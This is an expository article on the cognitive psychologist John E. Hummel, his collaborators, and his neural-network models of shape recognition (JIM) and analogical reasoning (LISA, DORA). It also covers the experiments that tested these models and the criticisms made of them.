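# John E. Hummel: his career and his models of shape recognition and relational thought

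## Who is John Hummel, and what problem has he worked on?

John E. Hummel is a cognitive psychologist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He studies how a brain or an artificial neural network can represent relations, such as a lion being larger than a monkey, and reason from them. Since the late 1980s he has built computer models of vision and thought out of simple units that loosely resemble neurons, and he has also run experiments on people. Most of this work centers on three models he built with collaborators: JIM, a network that recognizes shapes; LISA, which reasons by analogy; and DORA, which learns new relations from examples.

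On his University of Illinois research page, Hummel writes that the ability to perceive and reason about relations is, along with language, the major factor that separates human thinking from that of other animals, and that "it is what makes us the dominant species on the planet". He calls his models symbolic neural networks. To some of his colleagues that would sound like a contradiction, because symbols belong to logic and computer programs, and many people who build neural networks have hoped to do without them. Hummel wants neural networks to produce symbols, as the title of his 2011 article, *Getting Symbols Out of a Neural Architecture*, suggests.

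### From Minnesota to Illinois

Hummel took his PhD at the University of Minnesota, where he trained with Irving Biederman. Biederman's theory of vision holds that people recognize an object by finding its "geons", the simple volumes, such as bricks and cones, that make it up. The University of Illinois list of Hummel's papers begins with two from 1988 that he wrote with Biederman and others. One of them, *From Image Edges to Geons*, already takes a connectionist approach, using a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. A conference paper on "dynamic binding" followed in 1990, and in 1992 Hummel and Biederman published the full model, JIM, in *Psychological Review*.

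By then Hummel was probably on the faculty of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His university pages don't give appointment dates, but his students' dates suggest that he moved to UCLA in about 1991 and to Illinois in about 2004 or 2005. Neurotree's *John E. Hummel*, an academic family tree that its users edit, lists Brian Stankiewicz as his graduate student at UCLA from 1991, two more UCLA students finishing in 2004, and Eric Taylor starting with him at Illinois in 2005. Either move date could be off by a year or more, since students sometimes start before an adviser arrives and finish after the adviser has left.

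He has stayed at Illinois since. In late October 2026 the university's psychology directory still listed him as Professor, with no emeritus title. He also appears in the philosophy directory and is a faculty affiliate of the informatics program, with psychology as his home department. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (Hummel and Heaton, 2025) lists all three as his affiliations.

### The collaborators

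JIM implemented Biederman's theory of shape as a working network, and Biederman and Hummel continued to publish together until 1997. After that, Hummel continued to work on vision with Stankiewicz, Jun Saiki, Collin Green and others, and much of this work examined the role of attention in shape perception.

Hummel began working on analogy with Keith Holyoak, a psychologist of reasoning. Holyoak was already at UCLA when Hummel arrived, having been a professor there since 1986, according to a curriculum vitae (Holyoak, 2026). Their first joint paper appeared in 1992, and the two long papers that set out the LISA model followed in 1997 and 2003. On an old University of Illinois lab page, *Research Topics*, Hummel says he developed the model "working with Keith Holyoak". They and their colleagues later applied it to children's development, aging, and the reasoning of patients with frontotemporal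 dementia.

Leonidas (Alex) Doumas began as Hummel's graduate student at UCLA. Their joint papers started in 2004 and led to the 2008 article, written with Catherine Sandhofer, that presented DORA. According to the old lab page, Doumas was a postdoctoral researcher at Indiana University at about that time, testing the model's assumptions while still working on it with Hummel. Doumas was also first author of the sequel, published in 2022. The most recent of Hummel's regular co-authors is Rachel Heaton, of the School of Art and Design at Illinois. In 2023, Heaton and Hummel co-authored a set of papers, led by Jeffrey Bowers, that criticize deep neural networks as models of human vision. The two wrote the 2025 article without other co-authors.

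Hummel also co-wrote a paper on attitudes to vaccination, a subject well outside his main research. The 2015 experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its first author was Zachary Horne, listed among the graduate students on the University of Illinois' *Current lab members* page, and the other authors were Derek Powell and Holyoak. The team measured adults' attitudes to vaccination, then had one group read about the dangers of diseases such as measles, another read evidence against the supposed link between vaccines and autism, and a control group read about something unrelated. Attitudes improved most in the group that read about the diseases, while rebutting the autism claim did no better than the control text. When other researchers criticized the study, the team restated its finding in the title of its reply, which Neurotree lists as *Highlighting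 Risks of Diseases Shifts Vaccine Attitudes*. The experiment measured attitudes, however, not whether people had their children vaccinated.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network has four units, one each for red, blue, square and circle, and each unit becomes active when its feature is anywhere in the picture. A red square beside a blue circle activates all four units, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. A later stage that receives only those activities can't distinguish the two pictures, because the activities don't represent which features go together. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

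The same problem arises in thought. The relation in larger-than (lion, monkey) has two roles, the larger thing and the smaller thing, and each role has a filler, here the lion and the monkey. A network with one unit for each role and one for each animal will turn on the same four units for larger-than (lion, monkey) and larger-than (monkey, lion), so it has the same code for a true statement and a false one.

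An obvious fix is to add a unit for each combination, such as red-square, blue-circle, or lion-as-larger-thing. This is called static binding, or conjunctive coding. The two pictures then activate different units, which removes the ambiguity. The first problem is the number of units required. Ten colors and ten shapes need 20 units if the network codes them separately and 100 if it codes their combinations. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. A hundred two-place relations have 200 roles, and if any of 1,000 objects can fill any role, the network needs 200,000 role-filler units.

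The brain might have enough neurons to give every combination its own unit, but this kind of code has a more serious problem. If one unit stands for lion-as-larger-thing and another for lion-as-smaller-thing, the code doesn't show that both involve the same animal. Nor does it show that lion-as-larger-thing and monkey-as-larger-thing share a role. What the network learns about one combination does not carry over to the next, and it has no combination units at all for a new object.

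Dynamic binding keeps the original units and adds a temporary link between them. Hummel's models link units by when they fire, an idea that Hummel and Heaton credit to Christoph von der Malsburg and Joachim Buhmann. For larger-than (lion, monkey), the units for the larger role and for lion fire at the same moment, then fall silent while the units for the smaller role and for monkey fire, and the cycle repeats. For larger-than (monkey, lion), the same four units are active just as often, but the larger role now fires with monkey and the smaller role with lion. Synchrony, or firing at the same moment, encodes which object fills which role, and each unit represents the same thing in both cases. A new object needs only its own code to fill any role, which it does by firing in time with that role.

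Synchrony also has limits. The groups have to take turns firing, so each additional binding needs its own slot in the cycle. With too many bindings, some groups will overlap by accident, which creates false bindings. The network can therefore hold only a few bindings at once. The bindings also last only as long as the firing does, so they can't store facts long term. This is why Hummel has never proposed abandoning static binding. Hummel and Heaton hold that long-term memory needs static bindings, but that these alone cannot make a network symbolic.

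### Why roles and fillers need separate codes

Hummel's case for dynamic binding rests on inferences that depend only on which roles things fill. If x is larger than y, and y is larger than z, a person can conclude that x is larger than z without knowing what x, y and z are. Derek Penn, Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli named this ability role-based relational reasoning in 2008, and argued that it is what separates human minds from those of other apes. Hummel and Heaton treat it as the basis of logic and mathematics.

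To make inferences that don't depend on what fills a relation's roles, a network must represent those roles the same way whatever fills them. The neurons that stand for the roles of larger-than have to be the same when the relation links a lion to a monkey and when it links $2,000 to $1,000. Likewise, the neurons for lion must be the same in larger-than (lion, monkey) as in preys-on (lion, monkey). Otherwise the network has no record of what two statements share or how they differ. It would then lack "systematicity", a term Hummel and Heaton borrow from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The idea is roughly that anyone who can think that the lion is larger than the monkey can also think the reverse, and that a theory of the mind ought to explain why.

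In recent years Hummel has argued that binding is necessary but not sufficient for symbolic reasoning. Researchers have recorded synchronized firing of the kind his models need in monkeys, cats and even insects, none of which appear to reason symbolically. These recordings show that neurons can fire with the required timing, but do not by themselves show that a brain uses the timing to bind. Behavior also suggests that animals can bind. A housecat in a strange room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on, including surfaces unlike any it has seen. In a September talk to the Analogical Minds seminar, Hummel (2021) asked what such animals are missing if they can already bind.

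Part of his answer depends on how many places a predicate has. A cat needs only can-walk-on (surface), which has one role and one filler. Reaching for a glass depends on the distance between glass and hand, but because the hand is always one of the two terms, the brain can leave it out and use hand-distance (glass). This requires a separate set of neurons for each body part that matters. The same shortcut doesn't work for can-fit-inside (x, y), because both terms can vary. To represent this relation, a network has to hold two role bindings at once and also register that they belong to one statement. Synchrony between role and filler doesn't show which bindings belong together. If lion and dog are each bound to the larger role, and monkey and mouse to the smaller, nothing in the network shows whether the lion is larger than the monkey or than the mouse.

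Once a network can assemble whole statements, one statement can fill a role in another, as in knows (Mary, larger-than (nucleus, electron)). Hummel and Heaton calculate that binding alone can group n elements in at most 2<sup>n</sup> ways, or 1,024 for ten elements, while putting statements inside statements removes the upper limit. They think relational thought also needs a second ability, structure mapping, which is working out which elements of one situation correspond to which elements of another. Hummel has speculated that relational thought took so long to evolve because neither ability is useful without the other. His support for this comes from simulations, which can show what a design can do but not how it evolved.

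Many researchers reject the idea that minds need a symbol system. Hummel and Heaton name connectionists among those who have questioned it, from David Rumelhart's group in 1986 to Adrien Doerig and colleagues in 2023. Connectionists argue that training adjusts a network's connections until it gives the right answers, and that what looks like a rule may be only the sum of those adjustments. On this view, nobody has to build in separate codes for roles and fillers, and training may produce something like them if they help with the task. If people reason well only about the kinds of things they have met before, a theory that guarantees inference over any x, y and z explains an ability people do not have. Some researchers who study animal minds, including Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, also argue that humans differ from other apes in degree and not in kind.

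Hummel and Heaton ask what a brain would need if the symbol-system hypothesis were true. They say outright that defending the hypothesis is not their purpose, and they refer the reader to others for the evidence. The argument from x, y and z is a strong answer to their conditional question, because a system that generalizes to any filler does need some way to keep a role separate from what fills it. The argument leaves open to what extent human reasoning is that general, and whether a network could learn the separation through training, without a designer building it in.

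## How did his first model recognize shapes, and do people see that way?

Biederman published the theory behind JIM, recognition by components, in 1987. It treats an object as a few geons and the relations among them. A coffee mug is a curved cylinder on the side of an upright straight one. In *Human Image Understanding*, a 1991 report to the US Air Force, Biederman counted 24 geons. He estimated that two or three of them, with their relations, are enough to identify almost any object as, say, a mug, a lamp or a car.

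Geons differ in ways that stay the same when the viewpoint changes. The edges of a brick look straight from nearly any angle, but how long the brick looks depends on where the viewer stands. If people store shapes as geons, they should remember the kind of part better than its exact proportions. Eric Cooper and Biederman tested this in 1993 with altered pictures of objects such as a wineglass. When people saw two pictures at once, they spotted a change of proportions more easily than a change of geon. When they saw one picture after the other and had to rely on memory, a change of geon disrupted their matching far more than a change of proportions did, as Thoma (2002) reports in a doctoral thesis.

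Biederman and Cooper also looked for parts using priming, in which people name a picture faster because they recently saw it or something like it. They divided the lines of each picture between two drawings. In some pairs, each drawing had half the edges and corners of every part, while in others, each had half of the parts, drawn whole. When both drawings showed every part, seeing one helped people name the other as much as seeing the identical drawing did. When the drawings showed different parts, seeing one helped no more than seeing another object with the same name, such as an upright piano before a grand piano. The visual priming therefore seems to depend on parts rather than on individual lines or a model of the whole object.

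### From lines to an object

The full JIM model of 1992 has seven layers of cells. It takes a line drawing as input and, as output, activates a cell that stands for one object.

Given a drawing of a cone standing on a long, flat brick, Layer 1 of the model divides the picture into a 22-by-22 grid, with 48 cells at each location. Each cell responds to a short piece of edge at its location, depending on the edge's orientation, whether it is straight or curved, and whether it ends there or continues. Layer 2 has cells for corners, axes of symmetry and rough blobs. The drawing activates many cells in these two layers, but their activity alone does not show which edges belong to the cone and which to the brick.

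JIM sorts them with what Hummel and Biederman call fast enabling links. A link between two active cells makes them fire at the same moment. The links join only cells whose edges line up, run closely parallel or end at the same point, because such edges usually belong to the same part. So the cells for the brick's edges come to fire together, and the cells for the cone's edges fire together at a different time.

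The 55 cells of layer 3 can then describe one part at a time. When the cone's edges fire, they turn on the cells for a straight axis, a curved cross-section, nonparallel sides, and a vertical orientation. When the brick's edges fire, they turn on the same straight-axis cell, along with the cells for a straight cross-section, parallel sides, and a horizontal orientation. Other cells in the layer record roughly where each part is and how big it is.

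Layers 4 and 5 compute the relations from this information. The cells for above, smaller-than and perpendicular fire with the cone, and the cells for below, larger-than and perpendicular fire with the brick. The below cell doesn't specify what the brick is below, so JIM represents a relation between two parts as a separate property of each part. When an object has several parts, this can leave it unclear which part is above which.

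In layer 6, one cell learns to respond to the brick with all its properties and relations, and another does the same for the cone. These cells are static bindings, which JIM uses for its long-term memory. Layer 7 adds up the activity of layer 6 over time, so a single cell responds to the cone followed by the brick.

This depends on the two parts firing at different times. If they fire together by accident, the active cells in layer 3 represent a single part whose cross-section is both straight and curved, and the relation cells no longer have two separate parts to compare. No cell in layer 6 matches that mixture well. Such accidents become more likely as the number of parts grows. Biederman thought these failures could be the basis of a theory of visual attention.

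Moving or resizing the drawing changes which cells are active in the early layers, but the cone is still above the brick and smaller. In Hummel and Biederman's simulations, JIM learned an object from one view and then recognized it equally well at a new position or size, in mirror image, or rotated in depth. It did worse when they rotated the drawing in the plane of the page, which turns "above" into "beside". People show much the same pattern. In Biederman's experiments, priming was just as strong when the second picture showed the object at a new position or size, or from a new angle that left the same parts visible. Other researchers had already found that people are slower to recognize pictures tilted in the plane.

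Cooper and Biederman found that showing people an object's largest geon just before the object did not help them name it. JIM also accounts for this result, because a cell in its layer 6 needs both a part and that part's relations, and a geon on its own has no relations.

Hummel and Biederman simplified JIM's task. They supplied the axes of symmetry as part of the input, and signals crossed the enabling links almost instantly, faster than any signal could in a brain. The network also never had to find the edges in a photograph. Thoma notes that in 2002 no computer vision program could reliably pick out just the edges that define geons. Trees and clouds have no obvious parts, although Biederman replied that people rarely need to tell one oak from another by its exact shape.

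### A second, faster route

Speed was a more serious problem, and Hummel saw it as a reason to change the model. Groups of cells need time to synchronize their firing and to separate from other groups, yet people can recognize objects and scenes in about a tenth of a second. There was also evidence that binding features together takes attention. If recognition always depended on binding, a picture that people ignored should have no effect on what they recognize next, but experiments had shown that ignored pictures do have an effect.

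With Stankiewicz, Hummel proposed a hybrid model, JIM.2, in 1996, and he published its successor, JIM.3, in 2001. Both keep the structural description and add a quick route that uses static binding. Each cell on this route represents a shape at a particular place within the object, so the parts stay separate without relying on timing. The resulting code works like a stored view. Hummel calls it "holistic" because it does not represent the parts independently of their locations. It tolerates changes in the position and size of the whole object, but not a rearrangement of its parts. Both routes operate when someone attends to an object, but only the quick route operates when they ignore it.

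JIM's relation cells include above, below and beside, but not left or right, so a horse facing left and the same horse facing right have the same structural description. The quick route codes them differently because the head is in a different place. An attended picture should therefore prime both itself and its mirror image, while an ignored picture should prime only itself.

Stankiewicz, Hummel and Cooper confirmed this in three experiments, reported in *The Role of Attention in Priming for Left-Right Reflections of Object Images* (1998). People saw two line drawings, one on each side of the screen, and named the one inside a box. Then they named a single picture in the center, which showed the object they had just named, the object they had ignored, or a new one. Repeated objects appeared either in the same view or as a mirror image. Attended pictures primed both views, meaning people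 named them faster, but ignored pictures primed only the same view. People named the same view about 50 milliseconds faster than the mirror image, whether or not they had attended to the first picture.

Another possible explanation was that people store every picture as a view and that attention lets them flip it. Thoma, Hummel and Davidoff (2004), in *Evidence for Holistic Representations of Ignored Images*, tested this by cutting pictures in half and swapping the halves, so that a horse's head and front legs stood behind its hindquarters. Flipping a stored view would not undo the swap, but a structural description should still be useful because most of the parts and many of the connections between them are intact.

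In their first experiment, 42 people saw the two drawings for 120 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes to either one, and named the one in the box. About three seconds later they named a single picture, which was always intact. People took 813 milliseconds on average to name an object they had not seen before.

| First picture | Time to name the second picture (ms) | Time saved (ms) |
|---|---|---|
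| Attended, intact | 595 | 218 |
| Attended, split | 649 | 164 |
| Ignored, intact | 762 | 51 |
| Ignored, split | 816 | −3 |

A split picture saved 164 milliseconds when people attended to it and none when they ignored it. In both cases, the saving was 54 milliseconds smaller than with an intact picture, as expected if the quick route contributes equally with or without attention.

People had named the attended pictures but not the ignored ones, so repeating a word could explain some of the faster naming. A second experiment, with 42 participants, compared a split picture of the same object with an intact picture of a different object that had the same name. When attended, the split picture sped up naming by 74 milliseconds more, so a good part of the priming was visual. In a third experiment, the second picture of a split object was also split. Ignoring a split picture still did not help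 people name exactly the same picture moments later. This makes sense if priming requires a match with something already in memory, since people have no stored view of a horse cut in half. It is hard to explain if ignored pictures prime only lines and corners.

Later studies mostly fit this account. When Thoma, Davidoff and Hummel (2007) rotated pictures of objects that people usually see upright, an ignored picture primed recognition of the same picture only when it was upright. Wakui, Thoma and de Fockert (2016), in *View-sensitive ERP repetition effects indicate automatic holistic processing of spatially unattended objects*, again found priming from unattended objects only when the pictures were intact. Vernier and Humphreys, in *A deficit in contralesional object representation*, studied patients with parietal damage who had trouble attending to one side of space. The patients were worse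 at matching objects to their mirror images than at matching identical pictures. One experiment that adapted Thoma's materials fits less well. Ignored pictures of half an object slowed people down, whereas the 2004 study had found no effect from ignored split pictures.

### The case for stored views

Hummel accepted part of a rival theory when he added the quick route. Researchers such as Shimon Edelman, Heinrich Bülthoff and Michael Tarr held that people remember an object as a set of views, and recognize a new view by comparing it with the remembered ones or interpolating between them. Their best evidence was that people are often slower to recognize an object from a new angle. The effect is large for bent paper clips, and some studies found it even for single geons, which people should recognize equally well from almost any angle according to Biederman's theory.

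Biederman replied that his theory predicts that rotation will impair recognition whenever it hides a part or reveals a new one, and that the paper clips in a set have no distinctive parts. With Peter Gerhardstein, he replaced the middle segment of each clip with a different geon, and most of the impairment disappeared. This showed that distinctive parts reduce the effect of viewpoint, but it didn't explain why rotation also impaired recognition of single geons.

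Hummel's main objection to view-based models was that they don't handle the same changes people do. A system that relied only on the geometry of views could recognize an object after any rotation, but not after a change in its shape. People have trouble with some rotations, yet they can recognize a child's drawing of a car that resembles no real car.

View-based theories have an advantage when people need to tell a Ford Mustang from other cars, because a code that records only whether parts are straight or curved discards the differences that matter. In *MetriCat*, Stankiewicz and Hummel (1996) doubted that adding holistic views would solve this. Holistic codes are faster to produce, so people should recognize a Mustang as a Mustang before they recognize it as a car, but they do the reverse. Stankiewicz and Hummel proposed a graded code that changes steeply near the boundary between straight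 and curved and only slightly beyond it. Increasing curvature from 0 to 1 on their scale changes the code by 0.231, while increasing it from 10 to 11 changes it by 0.00044. In simulations, their network recognized an object's general class before the particular object, but they tested it on only four very simple objects.

Edelman and Nathan Intrator offered a more direct challenge in 2003. Their model stores fragments of objects, such as the upper half, and ties each fragment to a region of the visual field. They argued that it could represent structure systematically with static binding alone. The title of Hummel's reply, *Effective Systematicity In, Effective Systematicity Out*, implies that the model produced only the systematicity its designers had put in.

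In the fragment model, the front of a horse activates different units depending on whether it is on the left or right of the picture. Thoma and colleagues conclude that, under this model, a split horse should not prime an intact one, yet it does when people attend to it. Edelman and Intrator could let attention shift fragments from one region to another, but their model would then represent parts separately from their places, as Hummel says it must. Bartlett Mel's model predicts too much priming. It recognizes objects from a list of features and ignores where they are, so a split picture should prime an intact one even without attention.

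### Deep networks as models of vision

In the 2010s, many vision researchers turned from both kinds of theory to deep neural networks, which learn to classify objects from very large collections of photographs. These networks predicted some human errors, and brain activity in response to pictures, better than any other available model, and many researchers called them the best models of human vision. Bowers, Hummel, Heaton and their co-authors disputed that claim in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023).

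Bowers and his co-authors argued that a high prediction score doesn't show that a network sees as people do. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, since things shaped like elephants also have elephant skin. A network that used only texture could therefore predict the responses of a brain that used shape. To find out which a system uses, a researcher has to vary them separately, as experimental psychologists do. They concluded that deep networks explained almost none of the results from such experiments.

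One of their examples came from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who gave people and networks pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually answered "cat", while standard networks tended to answer "elephant". In another study, Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović, Hummel and Bowers either changed the relations between an object's parts or moved the parts without changing those relations. The number of changed relations best predicted how people responded, whereas the networks were equally sensitive to all the changes. Training networks on objects that differed only in their relations did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

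The journal published the article with commentaries. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks counts against those networks, not the whole approach. James DiCarlo and colleagues wanted to turn psychological findings into shared tests for every model, and said a theory of vision has to work on actual images. JIM does not meet that standard, because it needs a clean line drawing with the axes supplied. In their response, Bowers and his co-authors agreed that deep networks would have an important role in modeling vision, but still objected to how researchers compare networks with people and to claims of similarity that they thought the evidence did not support.

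Newer networks have weakened the general form of the criticism. In 2025 Fenil Doshi, Thomas Fel, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez tested 86 vision models on pairs of pictures that showed different kinds of objects made from the same pieces, arranged differently. A model that relied on the pieces alone could not get both right. Scores varied widely, and the best came from networks trained without labels or trained to match images with text, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Training can make a network sensitive to how parts are arranged, even without built-in geons or synchrony. The test does not show whether these networks represent a relation separately from the parts it connects, since a network could pass by learning many particular arrangements.

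## How does his LISA model reason by analogy?

LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies) keeps JIM's use of synchrony and adds units that join the roles of a relation into one statement, something JIM could not do. Hummel and Holyoak designed LISA to model analogy, in which people use a familiar situation to make sense of a new one.

Hummel and Holyoak (1997) give the example of the atom and the solar system, where the sun corresponds to the nucleus, not the electrons. Suppose someone knows that a star is larger than its planet and that the planet orbits the star, and then reads that an atom's nucleus is larger than its electron. To use the analogy, they must recall the star and planet, match the star to the nucleus and the planet to the electron, and guess that the electron orbits the nucleus.

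### From one statement to another

LISA represents larger-than (nucleus, electron) with units at four levels. Semantic units at the bottom stand for features, such as "dense" for the nucleus or "size" for the larger role. Above them, each object and each role has its own unit. The third level has a unit for each binding of a role to an object, here larger+nucleus and smaller+electron. At the top, a proposition unit connects to both bindings to mark them as parts of the same statement.

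The star and planet have their own units at the upper three levels. Even the "larger" role has one unit in the description of the atom and another in the description of the star. The two descriptions share only the semantic units, so activity can at first pass between them only through those units.

When larger-than (nucleus, electron) enters working memory, its proposition unit excites both role-binding units, which inhibit each other. Random noise causes one of them, such as larger+nucleus, to become active first. It switches on the units for the larger role and the nucleus, and these switch on their features in a single burst. After about 12 to 25 milliseconds, according to Hummel and Heaton, an inhibitory unit silences the binding and smaller+electron becomes active. The bursts alternate for as long as the proposition stays active. Long-term memory does not require firing, because the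 role-binding units store the same links as static bindings.

The bursts also retrieve memories. Larger+nucleus shares features with larger+star, and smaller+electron shares features with smaller+planet, so thinking about the atom tends to activate larger-than (star, planet). Other stored statements respond too, and they inhibit one another until the best match dominates. Whole situations compete in the same way. Hummel and Holyoak call the firing situation the "driver" and the responding one the "recipient."

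LISA finds the correspondences by the same process, but it also strengthens the connection between a unit in the driver and a unit of the same type in the recipient whenever both are active together. The star responds while the nucleus is firing, so LISA links those two, and it links the electron to the planet in the same way. These mapping connections record the correspondences. They also carry activity, so an early match influences later ones.

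Suppose the person also remembers that the planet is larger than its moon. Larger-than (nucleus, electron) now fits larger-than (star, planet) and larger-than (planet, moon) about equally well, so the nucleus could correspond to the star or to the planet. But if LISA has already matched a nucleus at the center of an atom to a star at the center of its system, the connection from nucleus to star favors larger-than (star, planet), and the electron maps to the planet rather than the moon.

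*Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture* (Hummel and Holyoak, 2003) explains how LISA keeps its matches one-to-one. When the nucleus gains an excitatory connection to the star, it also gains inhibitory connections to the other objects in the recipient, and the star gains inhibitory connections to the other objects in the driver.

The same inhibition lets LISA detect what the new case lacks. To draw an inference, LISA makes the known case the driver and fires orbits (planet, star). The planet activates the electron and the star activates the nucleus, but the description of the atom contains nothing about orbiting. The statement it does contain is already matched to another, so that statement receives only inhibition. When every candidate is inhibited, LISA recruits new units, which learn connections to whatever is firing with them. The result is orbits (electron,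 nucleus). This inference is only a guess, and physicists no longer think electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle a star.

Someone who knows that Alice loved Sam, Sam loved Betty, and Alice was jealous of Betty, and then hears that John loves Mary and Mary loves George, will expect John to be jealous of George. Researchers call this kind of inference copying with substitution and generation. Holyoak and Hummel (2000) argue in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* that it requires a record of who fills which role, because a general resemblance between the two stories suggests only that somebody will be jealous of somebody. Once LISA has matched two such cases, it can also keep what they share and drop the rest, which leaves a general rule, or schema, about unrequited love.

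### A few statements at a time

Synchrony limits LISA's working memory to a few bindings, so it has to map a long story one or two statements at a time. *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning*, a later study that used LISA and its successor DORA, describes how statements compete for the next turn. A statement is more likely to win if it is important to the reasoner's goal, if related statements have just fired, or if it has not fired recently itself. When inhibition is weak, the choice becomes more random, and LISA may never find a consistent mapping.

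The best-known rival, the Structure-Mapping Engine, has no such bottleneck in its original form. Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner published it in 1989. It takes two descriptions written as logical statements, finds possible local matches between them, groups the matches into consistent clusters, and merges the clusters into one overall mapping. It would compare all the statements about the atom and the planetary system at once.

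The original engine also required matching relations to have the same number of roles. People can see that kill (Bill, Fred) corresponds to cause (Jack, die (Joe)), although the first statement has two role bindings and the second has three. Hummel and Heaton report that LISA can also make this match.

The contrast in timing has become less sharp. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) describe a version of the engine that merges its clusters quickly, in time that grows roughly as n<sup>2</sup> log n, and that can extend a mapping as new information arrives. This version works in steps because a task supplies information that way, whereas LISA does so because it can't hold everything at once, even when all the information is available.

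Because of that limit, LISA predicts that mapping goes better when the driver is the more coherent story. The driver fires a few statements at a time, while the recipient responds all at once, so causal links in the driver help by bringing the right statements into working memory together. Most theories assumed instead that matching A to B gives the same result as matching B to A, and that direction matters only later, when people draw inferences.

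Kubose, Holyoak and Hummel (1997), in *Asymmetries in Analogical Mapping*, tested LISA and people on pairs of stories with the same structure. Each story either had causal content or lacked it. Both LISA and the participants mapped more accurately from a causal story to a noncausal one than in the opposite direction. Causal content in the story they mapped to helped only if the story they mapped from had it too.

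The team then used two richer stories in *Mapping Asymmetries in Analogical Problem Solving* (1998). In one, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of troops along several roads. In the other, a doctor has to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The doctor can do this by aiming weak rays at the tumor from several directions, but only the fortress story includes its solution, which makes that story more coherent.

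| Direction of mapping | Correct mappings | Tumor problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress to tumor | 88% | 45% |
| Tumor to fortress | 76% | 31% |

LISA showed the same asymmetry in mapping. *The role of textual coherence in incremental analogical mapping* (2002) reports four further experiments in which college students also mapped more accurately when they considered several statements together, but only if those statements jointly narrowed down the answer. This is good evidence that people map in pieces and that how they group the pieces matters. It doesn't show that their neurons bind by synchrony, since any model that works through one story in small groups of statements could make a similar prediction.

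### Damaging the model

Holyoak, Hummel and their colleagues also compared LISA with patients who have frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a form of dementia that can begin in the frontal lobes or the front part of the temporal lobes. Frontal damage tends to impair working memory and the ability to suppress distractions, while temporal damage tends to destroy knowledge of what things mean.

*A Neurocomputational Model of Analogical Reasoning and its Breakdown* (Morrison, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2004) began with ten pairs of pictures. In one pair, a man restrains a dog in the top picture, and a tree restrains a dog in the bottom one, which also shows a boy. The experimenter pointed to the man and asked what "goes with" him. The tree is the relational match because it plays the same role, but the boy looks more like the man. Seven frontal patients and six temporal patients were tested, and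 both groups chose the relational match less often than eight healthy people of similar age and education. When frontal patients did choose it, the two objects usually also looked somewhat alike or stood in the same position.

A second experiment separated the groups more clearly. Seven frontal patients, five temporal patients and ten controls solved 24 word problems, such as "play is to game as give is to party or take". The answer is "party", because one plays a game and gives a party, but "give" is more strongly associated with "take". In other problems the correct word had the stronger association, or the two were about equal. Frontal patients had particular trouble when the wrong word had the stronger association (p = .04 for the comparison with controls). Temporal patients did worse on all three kinds of problem.

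To simulate the patients, the team changed three settings in LISA.

| Setting | Controls | Frontal patients | Temporal patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for mapping connections | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Inhibition between units in the recipient | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Semantic connections lost | 10% | 10% | 75% |

Across 40 runs for each type of problem, LISA reproduced both patterns of error. Reducing either frontal setting alone was not enough to match the frontal patients, which suggests that they have lost two abilities. But the fit is only qualitative. The researchers chose the settings to represent the damage they thought the patients had, and the patient groups were very small.

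Later work supports the role they gave the frontal lobes. Krawczyk, Morrison and colleagues (2008), in *Distraction during relational reasoning*, found that frontal patients improved more than temporal patients when the answer choices no longer included tempting wrong ones. A much larger study, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025), tested 100 people with frontal damage. They averaged 68% on an analogy test, compared with 77% for 70 people with damage further back and 79% for 72 healthy people. The three groups did about equally well on a simple matching task. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe scored lowest on the analogy test, at 63%. LISA's settings do not distinguish between left and right frontal damage.

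### What critics dispute

Hummel and Holyoak gave each object and role in LISA its features by hand, so the model doesn't learn what a nucleus or a star is. Whoever chooses the features can make two things as similar as the analogy requires. Hummel and a colleague, Wilner, later developed an algorithm that generates features automatically, but its output is very hard to interpret, and a researcher can't control precisely how similar two objects will be. Hummel and Heaton therefore returned to hand-coding in 2025, but they chose features that gave no help or pointed to the wrong answer. This removes the suspicion that the features were chosen to produce the right answer, but it doesn't explain where the features come from.

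It is also uncertain whether brains use synchrony for this purpose. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (2022), a review, describes recordings that tie the timing of neurons to behavior. In one study, a monkey remembered the order of two pictures only when cells in its frontal cortex fired in the matching order. But remembering an order is very different from representing who is larger than whom. Hummel and Heaton call synchrony one approach to dynamic binding, which allows for others. If the brain uses another, the argument for separate role and filler codes could still hold, but LISA's explanation of why working memory is so small would fail, because it depends on bursts of firing that alternate.

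Robert Leech, Denis Mareschal and Richard Cooper went further in 2008, arguing in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that simple analogies need no mapping at all. On their account, seeing bread and then sliced bread primes the relation of cutting, or makes it more active. When an apple appears, the active relation leads directly to a cut apple. They trained a network on such changes, and it completed these analogies without a separate mechanism for comparing structures. They thought this better explained how children develop the skill, since children could solve analogies as soon as they had learned the relations involved.

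Relations can be primed. In a 2001 study that Holyoak co-wrote, the words "bear" and "cave" primed the pair "bird" and "nest". But in their reply to Leech and his colleagues, Holyoak and Hummel objected that the network had only learned which output goes with which input in a given context. They had made a similar complaint in 2000 about Mark St. John's network for understanding stories. After training on a million short texts, that network was given a story in which George decided to go to the airport. It typically completed the story with George going to the restaurant or the beach, where people had gone in its training texts.

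The reply is strongest for analogies with several relations, because priming *larger-than* does not determine whether the nucleus corresponds to the star or to the planet with a moon. For problems with a single relation, the critics have a better case. The network in *Context, cortex, and associations* (2013) learned pairs of items and the relation between them, without training on analogies, and then solved word problems like those Morrison and colleagues used. Deleting some of what it had learned reproduced the general decline seen after temporal damage. Morrison and colleagues simulated only their word problems, not the pictures with several relations, so their patient data don't show that people need LISA's mapping mechanism.

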